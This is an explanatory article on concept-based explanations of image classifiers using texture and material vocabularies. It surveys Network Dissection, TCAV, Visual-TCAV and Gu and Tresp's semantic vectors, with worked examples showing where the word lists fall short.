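# Explaining Image Classifiers with Texture and Material Words, and Where the Words Run Out

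## Texture and material as words for explaining an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stone wall", "picket fence" or "dalmatian". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Instead of a programmer writing their rules, a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of pictures. The resulting classifier can be very accurate without showing users why it gave a particular answer.

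One way to explain an image classifier's prediction is to use ordinary words for surfaces. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) does this for VGG16, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. In one example, the explanation is that the network predicts "stone wall" because the object has a cracked texture and its material is stone. "Cracked" comes from a list of 47 texture adjectives and "stone" from a list of 10 material names, both of which other researchers had compiled earlier for other purposes. The lists don't cover every object. Gu and Tresp acknowledge that none of the ten names describes the material of a dalmatian, and that none of the 47 adjectives describes the texture of a whole streetcar.

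The more usual kind of explanation is a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that marks the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Heatmaps are the most common way of presenting important regions, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). Some methods compute them by calculating how much the predicted class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others alter parts of the picture and measure how the score changes.

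A heatmap shows which region of an image influenced a classifier, but not which property of that region mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon, which ResNet50, an ImageNet network, labels "shovel". The heatmap marks the influential region but doesn't explain why anything there should count towards a shovel. The CRAFT method breaks the network's internal numbers into recurring components and finds two that drove the decision. One responds to dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels. The other responds to something like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. These components make the mistake understandable, although the names "dirt" and "ski pants" are human interpretations of sample image crops.

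For the stone wall the gain is similar. A wall may fill most of the photograph, in which case a heatmap that colours the wall adds little to the label. "Cracked" and "stone" name properties that other pictures can share, so a reader can draw a prediction from them: a smooth plastered wall ought to get a lower score. (Words alone give up the location, of course, which is why Fel and colleagues supply a heatmap for each concept.)

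A second weakness of heatmaps is that they can look like explanations but have little to do with what the network has learned. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a 2018 test in which some heatmap methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Words may well share this weakness, since a word can be true of the picture but irrelevant to the prediction. An explanation is called faithful if it states what the classifier used, not merely what is visible in the image.

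### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network processes them in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the previous layer, mostly by taking weighted sums and replacing negative results with zero. The new numbers are the layer's activations, and each position that holds one is a unit. Early layers respond to small patches of the picture, while later layers combine evidence from all over it.

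The activations of one layer, listed in order, form the image's feature vector at that layer. This vector can be long, as in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, where Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues removed the last layer of an ImageNet network and got 4,096 numbers for each image.

The last layer turns the feature vector into one class score per class. Write φ(x) for the feature vector of picture x, and w for the weights that the last layer holds for the class "stone wall". Apart from a constant, the score is

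score(x) = w · φ(x),

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Researchers can cut the network at any layer. The part before the cut turns a picture into activations, and the part after it turns activations into scores. Most concept-based methods leave both parts unchanged and look for directions at the cut, called concept vectors, that mean something to a person. One way to get a concept vector for "cracked" is to run many example images labelled "cracked" through the first part of the network and average the activations. Gu and Tresp do something close to this.

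It remains to compare a picture with a concept, and the common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of the vector a. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Doubling every entry of a vector changes nothing, so the measure compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall strength.

In a toy layer with three units, a picture has the feature vector (3, 4, 0), the concept vector for "cracked" is (4, 3, 0), and the one for "knitted" is (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The picture's cosine similarity to "cracked" is 24/25, or 0.96, which is twice its similarity to "knitted" of 12/25, or 0.48.

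But suppose that the last layer's weights for "stone wall" are (−3, 4, 0). The picture's score is −9 + 16 = 7. Moving the feature vector further towards "cracked" means adding a multiple of (4, 3, 0), which contributes −12 + 12 = 0 to the score. The picture is very close to "cracked", but that direction has no effect on the score. "Stone wall, because cracked" would therefore be a false explanation of the prediction, even though it describes the photograph fairly. Real layers have thousands of units and the numbers are never this simple, but cosine similarity does not rule this case out.

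### What counts as a concept

The word "concept" has no settled meaning in this field. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) quotes Poeta and colleagues, who define concepts as high-level features that people can interpret and that are important for the model's decision. It adds that in images, a concept can be a meaningful region. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) notes that some researchers treat image segments, such as the wheel of a vehicle, as concepts, while others use sets of words from a fixed dictionary.

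Poeta's definition requires a concept to be important to the model. That is awkward, because an explanation has to establish whether the network relies on a property such as crackedness. It is cleaner to define a concept as any visual property or thing that a person can name or recognise ("striped", "wood", "wheel") and to ask separately how important it is for a given prediction.

Low-level concepts describe surface appearance: texture, material and colour. They exclude objects, parts of objects and scenes, so "metal" is a low-level concept, but "wheel" and "streetcar" are not. Authors apply the label differently depending on what they are comparing. Sharan, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Recognizing Materials Using Perceptually Inspired Features*, call paper and plastic "high-level material categories" because they contrast these categories with simple image measurements. Gu and Tresp,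 who contrast materials with whole objects, count the same words as low-level.

Low-level words are useful because a few of them can describe many classes. "Knitted" applies to a bath towel, a sweater and a woollen hat, whereas an explanation by parts needs one set of words for streetcars and another for strawberries. Some low-level words are more informative than others. In the original example, "stone" is already in the class name "stone wall", so most of the explanation comes from "cracked".

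An explanation's vocabulary is the list of words it can contain. Having separate vocabularies for texture and material makes sense only if texture and material are different things.

### Texture and material

*Peripheral material perception* (Keshvari and Wijntjes, 2024) describes texture as a regular, statistical pattern in an image, and material as a richer notion that may depend on other cues. For example, the visible pattern on a tabletop may not show whether it is wood or plastic, and a viewer may have to go by the highlights or the overall shape. Sharan and colleagues illustrate the difference with three objects that have the same checkerboard pattern, one made of fabric, one of plastic and one of paper. They also show vehicles made of metal, plastic and wood, so knowing the kind of object isn't enough to identify the material either.

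Knowing the material does not tell you the pattern either. Cimpoi and colleagues observe that "veined" applies to both leaves and marble. Not all marble is veined, and a single piece can be veined, stratified and cracked at once.

The connection between a material and any one texture word is loose. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, labelled 1,000 photographs of ten materials with all 47 texture words. On average, knowing the material reduced the uncertainty about whether a texture word applied by about 14%, while knowing whether the word applied reduced the uncertainty about the material by about 0.5%.

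Texture words predict material better in combination. In their earlier work, Cimpoi and colleagues trained a detector for each of 47 texture words, then trained a second classifier to predict the material from the detector scores alone. It was right 55.9% of the time on the same ten materials, where guessing would give 10%. The texture and material lists therefore overlap somewhat, but "cracked" and "stone" still give mostly different information.

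Cimpoi and colleagues also say that texture attributes are subjective, because they depend on human judgement as well as on the object, whereas materials are objective. This seems right about the objects themselves. A wall is either stone or not, while two careful people can disagree over whether it is "bumpy" or "pitted". It is less clearly right about photographs, where people have to infer the material and sometimes get it wrong (they named the correct one for 84.9% of the pictures in the standard material collection). The distinction affects what could count as an error in an explanation, because someone could check "stone" against the wall but could check "cracked" only against how other people use the word.

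### How the two lists came about

The 47 adjectives come from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), built by Cimpoi and colleagues. They started with 98 English texture words from a 1997 psychological study and shortened the list. They dropped "corrugated" because it describes a surface's shape more than its look, and "messy" because it doesn't necessarily correspond to a visual feature. In 2015 they added that "messy" is highly subjective, although they regard all texture attributes as subjective. They also merged near-synonyms, making "coiled", "spiralled" and "corkscrewed" a single term.

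These were sensible choices for a dataset about visual patterns, but they left out "corrugated". An explanation that uses this vocabulary can only describe a corrugated iron roof with words like "grooved" or "lined".

The team downloaded about 100,000 images from Google and Flickr, using the adjectives and related terms as search queries. Paid online workers removed images that were poor, watermarked or not almost entirely filled by a texture. They received a dictionary definition of each word and examples of correct and incorrect matches, and three workers voted on each candidate image. The team then checked a shortlist of about 200 images per word by hand and kept 120 for each, 5,640 in total.

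Because several words can suit one picture, the team also collected additional labels. Asking about every word for every picture would have cost too much, so they did this for only twelve pictures per word. They used these pictures to estimate which words tend to occur together, then asked only about the likely words for the remaining pictures. This procedure misses some labels, but the team estimates that it finds all of them for at least 75% of the images.

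Because the texture had to fill the frame, researchers could study patterns without first having to find them in a cluttered scene. This creates a mismatch when the images are used to explain a classifier, because the example images for "cracked" show cracks from edge to edge, while the picture being explained may show a street, a vehicle and some sky.

Some of the words are also much easier to detect than others. Using features that predate neural networks for textures, Cimpoi and colleagues scored how well a detector for each word ranked the right pictures above the wrong ones, on a scale up to 100. "Chequered" reached about 96 and "cracked" about 84, but "porous" only 33 and "blotchy" 30. A modern network would presumably do better on all of them, but the spread suggests that some adjectives describe a specific look and others a range of loosely related looks, and that a concept vector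 for "porous" deserves less trust than one for "cracked".

The material names come from the *Flickr Material Database (FMD)*, which has ten categories: fabric, foliage, glass, leather, metal, paper, plastic, stone, water and wood. Each category has 50 close-up and 50 regular-view colour photographs, each with a mask that marks the relevant region. Sharan, Liu and colleagues picked every photograph by hand from about 50 candidates, aiming for variety in lighting, colour, shape and type of object. The fabric pictures, for instance, include a satin ribbon, a crocheted nylon cap, a stuffed toy snail and flannel bedding.

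FMD's creators wanted variety because earlier collections had so little. One popular collection, CUReT, has more than 200 photographs of each of 61 surfaces, but only one sponge, so a program could do well on it by memorising that sponge. FMD makes such shortcuts harder. But they built it to study how people recognise materials, which needed only ten common categories, and they didn't present those ten as a complete list of materials. Fur, skin, ceramic and brick are missing, so a method that must choose from the list will give a dalmatian some other material, as Gu and Tresp's method did when it chose "plastic".

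Researchers have dealt with the limits of such lists in four ways. Some match a fixed vocabulary to the network's activations, even though the best match may be poor. Others also use a fixed vocabulary but report the residual, the part of the evidence for a prediction that no word on the list accounts for. A third group has language models write a much longer list, then uses models that compare images with text to decide which words apply. A fourth group, including Fel and colleagues, extracts features from the network's activations first and looks for names for them afterwards.

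## Matching a fixed list of words to the inside of a network

The main argument for a fixed list is that an explanation can then fail. Researchers who choose the words and collect the labelled pictures before looking inside a network can't pick a flattering description afterwards. They can also run the same procedure on two networks and compare the results, which would mean little if each network had its own vocabulary.

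Two methods from 2017 established this approach, and researchers still use both. Network Dissection finds the word on the list that best fits each unit in a network. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with a word and measures whether pushing the network's activations towards it would raise the score of a class.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five collections of labelled pictures into one, named Broden. Its 1,197 concepts include 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, so fewer than one in ten are low-level. The rest are objects, parts of objects and scenes. (The counts for the six categories add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one.) The textures are the DTD adjectives with their pictures. The materials come from OpenSurfaces rather than FMD. A program gave every pixel one of the eleven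 colour names.

Most of Broden's labels apply to individual pixels, so they mark where in a picture the wood or the wheel is. But texture and scene labels apply to the whole picture.

The networks are convolutional, which means that they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. One set of weights produces a small grid of activations, called an activation map, and Bau and colleagues treat the whole grid as the output of a single unit. They label the unit as follows:

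1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region.
4. Compare the unit's region with the labelled region of every concept, and compute an overlap score for each.
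5. Give the unit the word with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The overlap score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region),

with both counts added up over all pictures that have labels of the relevant category. Suppose that a unit's region has 1,000 pixels, the region for "striped" has 800, and 72 pixels lie in both. The union has 1,000 + 800 − 72 = 1,728 pixels, so the score is 72/1,728, or about 0.042. The unit passes and counts as a "striped" detector.

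That is a loose standard for calling a unit a "detector". In this example, 928 of the unit's 1,000 pixels are not labelled striped, and the unit misses 91% of the striped area. Bau and colleagues reply that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports the comparisons between networks well, but it gives weaker support to any particular label. Many units score well above the minimum, and the best detectors for buses and airplanes score above 0.25.

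The threshold in step 2 also affects which kinds of words come out. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, describe one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best match for both is "brown". They chose the strict threshold to bring out specific concepts, but it puts common colours at a disadvantage. Every pixel has a colour label, so the unit's region is about 0.5% of the pixels counted when scoring a colour. The overlap score can't exceed the size of the smaller region divided by that of the larger, so a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.04, however closely the unit tracks it. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so the most common colours may well cover more than 12.5%.

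### What comparable counts can show

Because the list is the same for every network, we can compare networks by counting the different concepts that a layer's units match. Zhou and colleagues found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They also found more in networks trained to recognise scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet's objects. They warn that the measure may favour large networks, which have more units to match.

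Network Dissection also examined networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. Most of these networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One had learned to colour in grey pictures, so its input never contained colour, and the method found almost no colour detectors in it. This result is a test of the method itself, which would presumably have found more colour detectors if it assigned colour words by accident.

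A list of 1,197 words might be long enough that something on it would match any unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. Later layers can undo this rotation exactly, so the network could give the same answers as before. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Arbitrary directions in the layer mostly don't match words on the list, while the original units match far more often, so the labels reflect something about the units.

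This finding does not hold for every network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the rotation on three ImageNet networks. The number of interpretable units fell again in an ordinary ResNet-50. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 modified so that it no longer replaced negative numbers with zero at the end of each block of layers. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step at the end of its blocks. Before the rotation, these last two networks already had far fewer units that matched a concept than the ordinary ResNet-50. There is little reason to expect single units in such designs to correspond to words, and labeling units one by one may be the wrong way to find concepts in them.

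### How well the words fit

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, paid online workers saw fifteen pictures with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same kind of patches, and the workers didn't know which were which. The comparison covers only units that people had managed to describe, which were 57 of 96 in the first layer and 194 of 256 in the fifth.

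In the first layer the workers accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones. In the fifth layer the figures were 71% and 91%. Zhou and colleagues give the results by type of unit:

| Type of unit | First layer, method | First layer, people | Fifth layer, method | Fifth layer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 82% | 71% | 91% |
| Colour | 44% | 92% | 67% | 100% |
| Texture | 26% | 68% | 39% | 96% |
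| Material | none | none | 75% | 100% |
| Object | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few units. The first layer had only two object units, and the fifth had eight material units and 23 texture units. Still, texture has a low acceptance rate in both layers, and the improvement in the fifth layer comes mostly from its 114 object units.

Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to the word list, because Broden's colour and texture words suit only a minority of the units there. This can't fully explain the texture results. In the fifth layer, people found acceptable descriptions for nearly all the texture units, but the method supplied an acceptable one for only 39%. Either suitable words were missing from the 47 adjectives or the overlap score picked the wrong entry, and the evaluation does not separate the two. In some cases, the score does seem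 to have picked the wrong entry. The method labelled one unit "chequered" where people saw windows, and another "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

Bau and colleagues say that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even one that people understand easily. Zhou and colleagues add that some concepts are hard to name, such as "the corner of a room", and that others are too specific, so a unit for the legs of wooden stools may fail to qualify as a chair detector. The method also misses groups of units that represent a concept jointly. However, the cut-off means the method can leave a unit without a word, which is better than giving it the nearest available one.

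### From labelled units to a prediction

A label describes what a unit responds to, but not whether the unit affected a given answer. Zhou and colleagues work out that effect for a linear classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Like the "stone wall" score earlier, the class score is a sum of weights times activations. Here each unit contributes one term, which is its weight times its activation summed over the picture. Ranking the terms and listing the labels of the top units gives an explanation in words. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", the top units were those for person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier labelled another photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables", and the ranking suggests that this happened because the unit labelled "table" had responded to the ground.

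Because the arithmetic is exact, Network Dissection can support the claim that a particular unit contributed a particular amount to a prediction. But the label "striped" on that unit is not enough to show that stripes contributed that amount. A unit with an overlap score of 0.042 responds mostly to other things, and one of those may have been in the picture. Units without a label also contribute to the sum, but the explanation cannot describe what they respond to.

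Researchers now use Network Dissection mainly to evaluate other methods. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns directions in a network's activations by another method, then applies Network Dissection, with the same 0.04 cut-off, to count how many match a concept. In a ResNet18, the directions matched 269 concepts: 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour. More than half the texture words and most of the material words still had no match. The cause may lie in the network, since "porous" is of little use for recognising a kitchen, or it may lie in the labels.

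Others have kept the idea but changed the source of the words. According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), later methods label units with combinations of several concepts, or take labels from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes an attempt to replace Broden's human annotation with models that outline things in pictures automatically, and notes that the vocabulary was still limited to what those models could recognise. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses "network dissection" for a different task, sorting units that already have text-based labels into broader categories. In the last layer of one ResNet50, this gave 146 units for dogs and 31 for birds. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation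 Models* (2025) describes the original method as proven for convolutional networks but unexplored for newer designs such as diffusion models, which generate images.

### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts from the word instead of the unit. Its method accepts any concept for which the user can supply example images, so the list is fixed only during one analysis. In practice, many of the images come from existing collections, and Kim and colleagues took some of theirs from Broden.

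Suppose an analyst suspects that stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations by finding a flat boundary with the striped pictures mostly on one side. The concept vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

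The next step uses pictures of zebras. Write f(x) for the activations of zebra picture x at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score. The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation rises. If S(x) is positive, a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score of this picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. With 200 zebra pictures, 180 of them positive, it is 0.9.

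Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that these steps test two separate things. If the linear classifier accurately separates striped pictures from random ones, the layer encodes stripes in some form. Only the derivative gives evidence about whether the network uses stripes to recognize zebras.

The toy layer from earlier shows the difference. Its picture was very close to "cracked", but that direction had no effect on the "stone wall" score. The derivative is 0 for every picture, so TCAV does not report "cracked" as a reason for "stone wall". However, "cracked" would get a score of 0, the same as a concept that counts against the class. The example also shows that TCAV can only return 0 or 1 when everything after the chosen layer is linear, because the gradient is then the same for all pictures and either all of them count for the concept or none do.

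### The test against random pictures

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a concept vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the resulting TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value expected of a concept with no consistent effect. They leave concepts that fail the test out of the explanation. Other researchers compare the scores directly with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

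In the zebra example, the test removed "dotted", which had received a high score at one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important. Kim and colleagues obtained such results partly with relative vectors, which compare pictures of one texture with pictures of other textures instead of random scenes. A high score for "striped" then means that stripes matter more than dots to the network's classification of zebras, but it does not show how stripes compare with the shape of the animal.

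They also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out how much each network relied on the image rather than the caption, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, reliance on the image varied between networks, and the TCAV score for the image rose and fell with the accuracy. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps from the networks picked the more important concept, image or caption, 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

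This is good evidence for TCAV, but captions and cucumbers are easy to tell apart. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known feature of skin lesions, on pictures matched so that six other features hardly differed between those with and without it. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16, but failed on all four that used a vision transformer, a non-convolutional design. Another method got all 16 right by generating pictures with more or less of a feature and measuring how the classifier's score changed. TCAV's results also agreed poorly between two networks of the same design trained from different random starting points. The features of a skin lesion aren't the DTD adjectives, so the success rate may not carry over to "striped".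 But the experiment shows that a concept can pass a significance test without being the one the classifier learned.

Part of the reason is that TCAV measures association. If two properties usually occur together in the example images, the vector for one will partly represent the other. People who use concept vectors to find and remove unwanted shortcuts have the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking the pictures with and without the shortcut from a single class, so that the vector does not also pick up the class's genuine features.

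The yes-or-no count causes a different problem, which Schnoor and colleagues analyse. For a concept with almost no influence, S(x) is close to zero, and its sign depends on which pictures happen to be chosen. Adding more pictures makes the concept vector more stable but not the count, because the sign of a number so close to zero is still random. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero contributes about one half, and recommend using all the available pictures for a single vector instead of splitting them among many.

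There is also no settled way to compute the vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on both the random pictures and the training of the linear classifier. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. *ConEx* (2026) uses this difference of means to build concept heatmaps, on the grounds that it is less sensitive to disturbances than a trained classifier.

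Even a stable TCAV score describes a whole class, so it does not explain why the network called one particular picture a zebra. A score of 0.9 for stripes means that more stripes would have raised the network's output for "zebra" on 90% of the zebra pictures. The score does not measure the size of the increase, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture gets a perfect score.

### Visual-TCAV

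*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to single pictures. It computes the concept vector as a difference of means and averages it over all positions, which leaves one number for each activation map. It then multiplies each map by its number, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero to get a heatmap for the concept. The heatmap is scaled using the example images, so full strength means the concept is about as strong as in a typical picture of it.

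The heatmap shows where the network registers "spotted", but not whether this mattered for the class. To measure that, De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients, an existing technique that divides a class score among the activations. It moves the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps (300 here) and adds up each activation's contribution along the way. For a linear last layer, this gives the same products of weight and activation that Zhou and colleagues rank. To get the concept's attribution, Visual-TCAV takes the positive contributions, weights them by how strongly each activation map belongs to the concept, and adds them up only where the heatmap is active.

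The method used all 120 DTD pictures for each texture word as examples. When an ImageNet network labelled an ox as a dalmatian, the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to "spotted".

De Santis and colleagues checked Visual-TCAV with a variation on the caption experiment, replacing the captions with coloured squares containing letters. They trained networks on pictures with different proportions of these tags and tested them on pictures with the wrong tags. As the networks relied more on the tags, their accuracy fell and Visual-TCAV's attributions shifted accordingly, while TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects. One network had learned to predict "zebra" whenever the cucumber and taxi tags were absent, so it ignored the zebra tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave that tag an attribution near zero.

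However, dropping the negative contributions can make an attribution misleading. The toy layer can be treated as three activation maps with one position each. The picture (3, 4, 0) and the weights (−3, 4, 0) give contributions of −9, 16 and 0. Visual-TCAV discards the −9, which leaves only the second map's contribution. The vector for "cracked", (4, 3, 0), is rescaled to (1, 0.75, 0). If the heatmap is at full strength and "stone wall" is the top class, "cracked" receives an attribution of 0.75, even though moving towards "cracked" has no effect on the score. Such an attribution reflects how much of the evidence for the class overlaps with the concept, and ignores the evidence against the class.

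De Santis and colleagues state two further limits. Attributions for different concepts may overlap, as they would for "car" and "wheel", so they can't be added up to account for the whole score. Without a total to compare them with, the method also can't show that the words tested were the ones that mattered. An analyst who tries "spotted", "striped" and "dotted" on the ox will learn how the three compare, but not whether an untested property counted for more.

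## Explaining a prediction by its closest texture and material

The simplest way to put a single prediction into words, used by Gu and Tresp, is to turn every word on the two lists into a vector and report the closest texture and the closest material. Their method needs one pass of the picture through the network and 57 comparisons. Unlike TCAV, it has no separate step to check whether a word affects the class score. Gu, Zhao and Tresp (2021) published a later version of the work, *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

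### Building a semantic vector

Gu and Tresp call the vector for a concept its semantic vector. It covers all the units of a layer because the evidence for a concept is usually spread over many of them. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) had measured this spread for object classes. In the fifth layer of an ImageNet network, most classes needed around 30 to 40 of the 256 units to reach 90% of the full performance, though people, cars and cats needed fewer.

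The first step discards the strength of each unit's activation, replacing it with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gu and Tresp rely on two earlier findings that this loses little information. Agrawal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a layer's activations before and after this simplification. For the first fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, the score fell only from 71.7 to 71.5 out of 100. For the first layer of the network it fell from 25.1 to 17.7, so the simplification suits only late layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to rebuild pictures from the activations of AlexNet. At the first fully connected layer, knowing which units were active was enough to rebuild the picture almost as well as with the exact values.

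Gu and Tresp use the corresponding layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units. Write a_i for the list of ones and zeros that example image i produces. If k units are active, the length of a_i is √k. The semantic vector v_c for concept c takes three more steps:

1. Divide each list by its length: â_i = a_i / |a_i|.
2. Add up the results over all example images: A = â_1 + â_2 + … + â_M.
3. Divide the sum by its length: v_c = A / |A|.

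This is the best possible choice in a precise sense. Gu and Tresp want the vector of length 1 whose cosine similarities to the example images have the largest total. When two vectors both have length 1, their cosine similarity is just their dot product, so for any candidate v the total is

â_1 · v + … + â_M · v = A · v = |A| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between A and v. The example images fix |A|, so only the angle can change. The total is largest when θ is 0, that is, when v points the same way as A.

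A toy layer with four units and three example images shows the steps:

| Image | Activations | Active or not | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 2.1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0, 4.0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) |

The last column adds up to (2.121, 1.414, 0.707, 0), which has length 2.646. Dividing by that length gives the semantic vector (0.802, 0.535, 0.267, 0). Its cosine similarities to the three images are 0.945, 0.945 and 0.756, a total of 2.646. Using the direction of the first image instead would give 1, 1 and 0.5, a total of 2.5.

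The third unit had the strongest activation, 4.0, but its entry is small because it was active in only one image. The entries here are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 : 0, which matches the number of images in which each unit was active. Gu and Tresp present this proportionality as a general property of semantic vectors, but it holds exactly only when every image has the same number of active units. Otherwise, an image with few active units gives each of them more weight.

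A single vector is a poor summary of a concept if the example images differ a lot. Gu and Tresp grouped each concept's images by similarity and found that one group always contained most of them, so they use one vector per concept. They measure spread as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vector and its example images. In the toy layer it is 1 − 2.646/3, or about 0.12. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, those with a larger spread tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.52). "Scale" had a very large spread and "indigo bird" a very small one. They don't give the spread for the texture words, though it would help show which ones a single vector summarises poorly. The pictures for "porous", which is hard for detectors to recognise, may well be more varied than those for "chequered".

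### Seven predictions in words

Gu and Tresp computed vectors for the 47 DTD textures, the ten FMD materials and 11 colours from the Google-512 collection. They also computed one for each ImageNet class from its training pictures. The class vectors form sensible groups when plotted in two dimensions. Living things are separate from artefacts, and each group contains smaller clusters.

To relate a texture to a class, they take the cosine similarity of the two semantic vectors. "Striped" comes out as closer to "zebra" than the other textures do. For a single picture they say only that the explanation works similarly. The natural reading is that they compare the picture's own activations with every texture vector and every material vector, and report the highest in each list. They give seven examples:

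| Prediction | Closest texture | Closest material | Rejected by Gu and Tresp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone wall | cracked | stone | |
| Water bottle | crystalline | glass | |
| Picket fence | grooved | wood | |
| Bath towel | knitted | fabric | |
| Strawberry | bumpy | foliage | |
| Dalmatian | freckled | plastic | plastic |
| Streetcar | porous | metal | porous |

Most people would accept the words for the stone wall and the bath towel. They would also accept the words for the picket fence, if "grooved" can describe a row of narrow gaps as well as channels cut into a surface. "Crystalline" and "glass" suit a clear water bottle, although clear plastic can look much the same.

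"Foliage" for the strawberry is more doubtful. Gu and Tresp don't object to it, and a strawberry does have leaves, but the fruit isn't foliage, and FMD has no category that suits it better. By their judgement, 12 of the 14 words are acceptable, though a stricter reader might accept only 11. Neither count gives an error rate, because the seven illustrations aren't a random sample of predictions.

The two words they reject are wrong in different ways. For the dalmatian, any of the ten materials would have been wrong. For the streetcar, they object only that no adjective fits the whole vehicle, so one might still suit a part of it, such as a grille or a row of windows. The method can't distinguish a word that fits the whole object from one that fits a part, because a fully connected layer produces one vector for the entire photograph, with no separate activations for each position. That vector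 also includes the background, so even a correct word such as "metal" could have come partly from the rails.

### Why the method always finds a word

Choosing the material word with the highest cosine similarity to an image always gives an answer, even when all ten similarities are small. For example, a picture of a dalmatian will be matched to "fabric", "plastic", "stone" or one of the other seven materials.

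Suppose the toy vector above stands for "cracked", and the only other texture on the list, "porous", has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). A picture of a streetcar produces the activations (0, 0, 3, 4). Its cosine similarity is 0.16 to "cracked" and 0.36 to "porous", so the explanation is "porous". But the picture's strongest activation is in the fourth unit, where both words have a zero, so the choice depends only on the third unit and leaves out most of what the layer computed.

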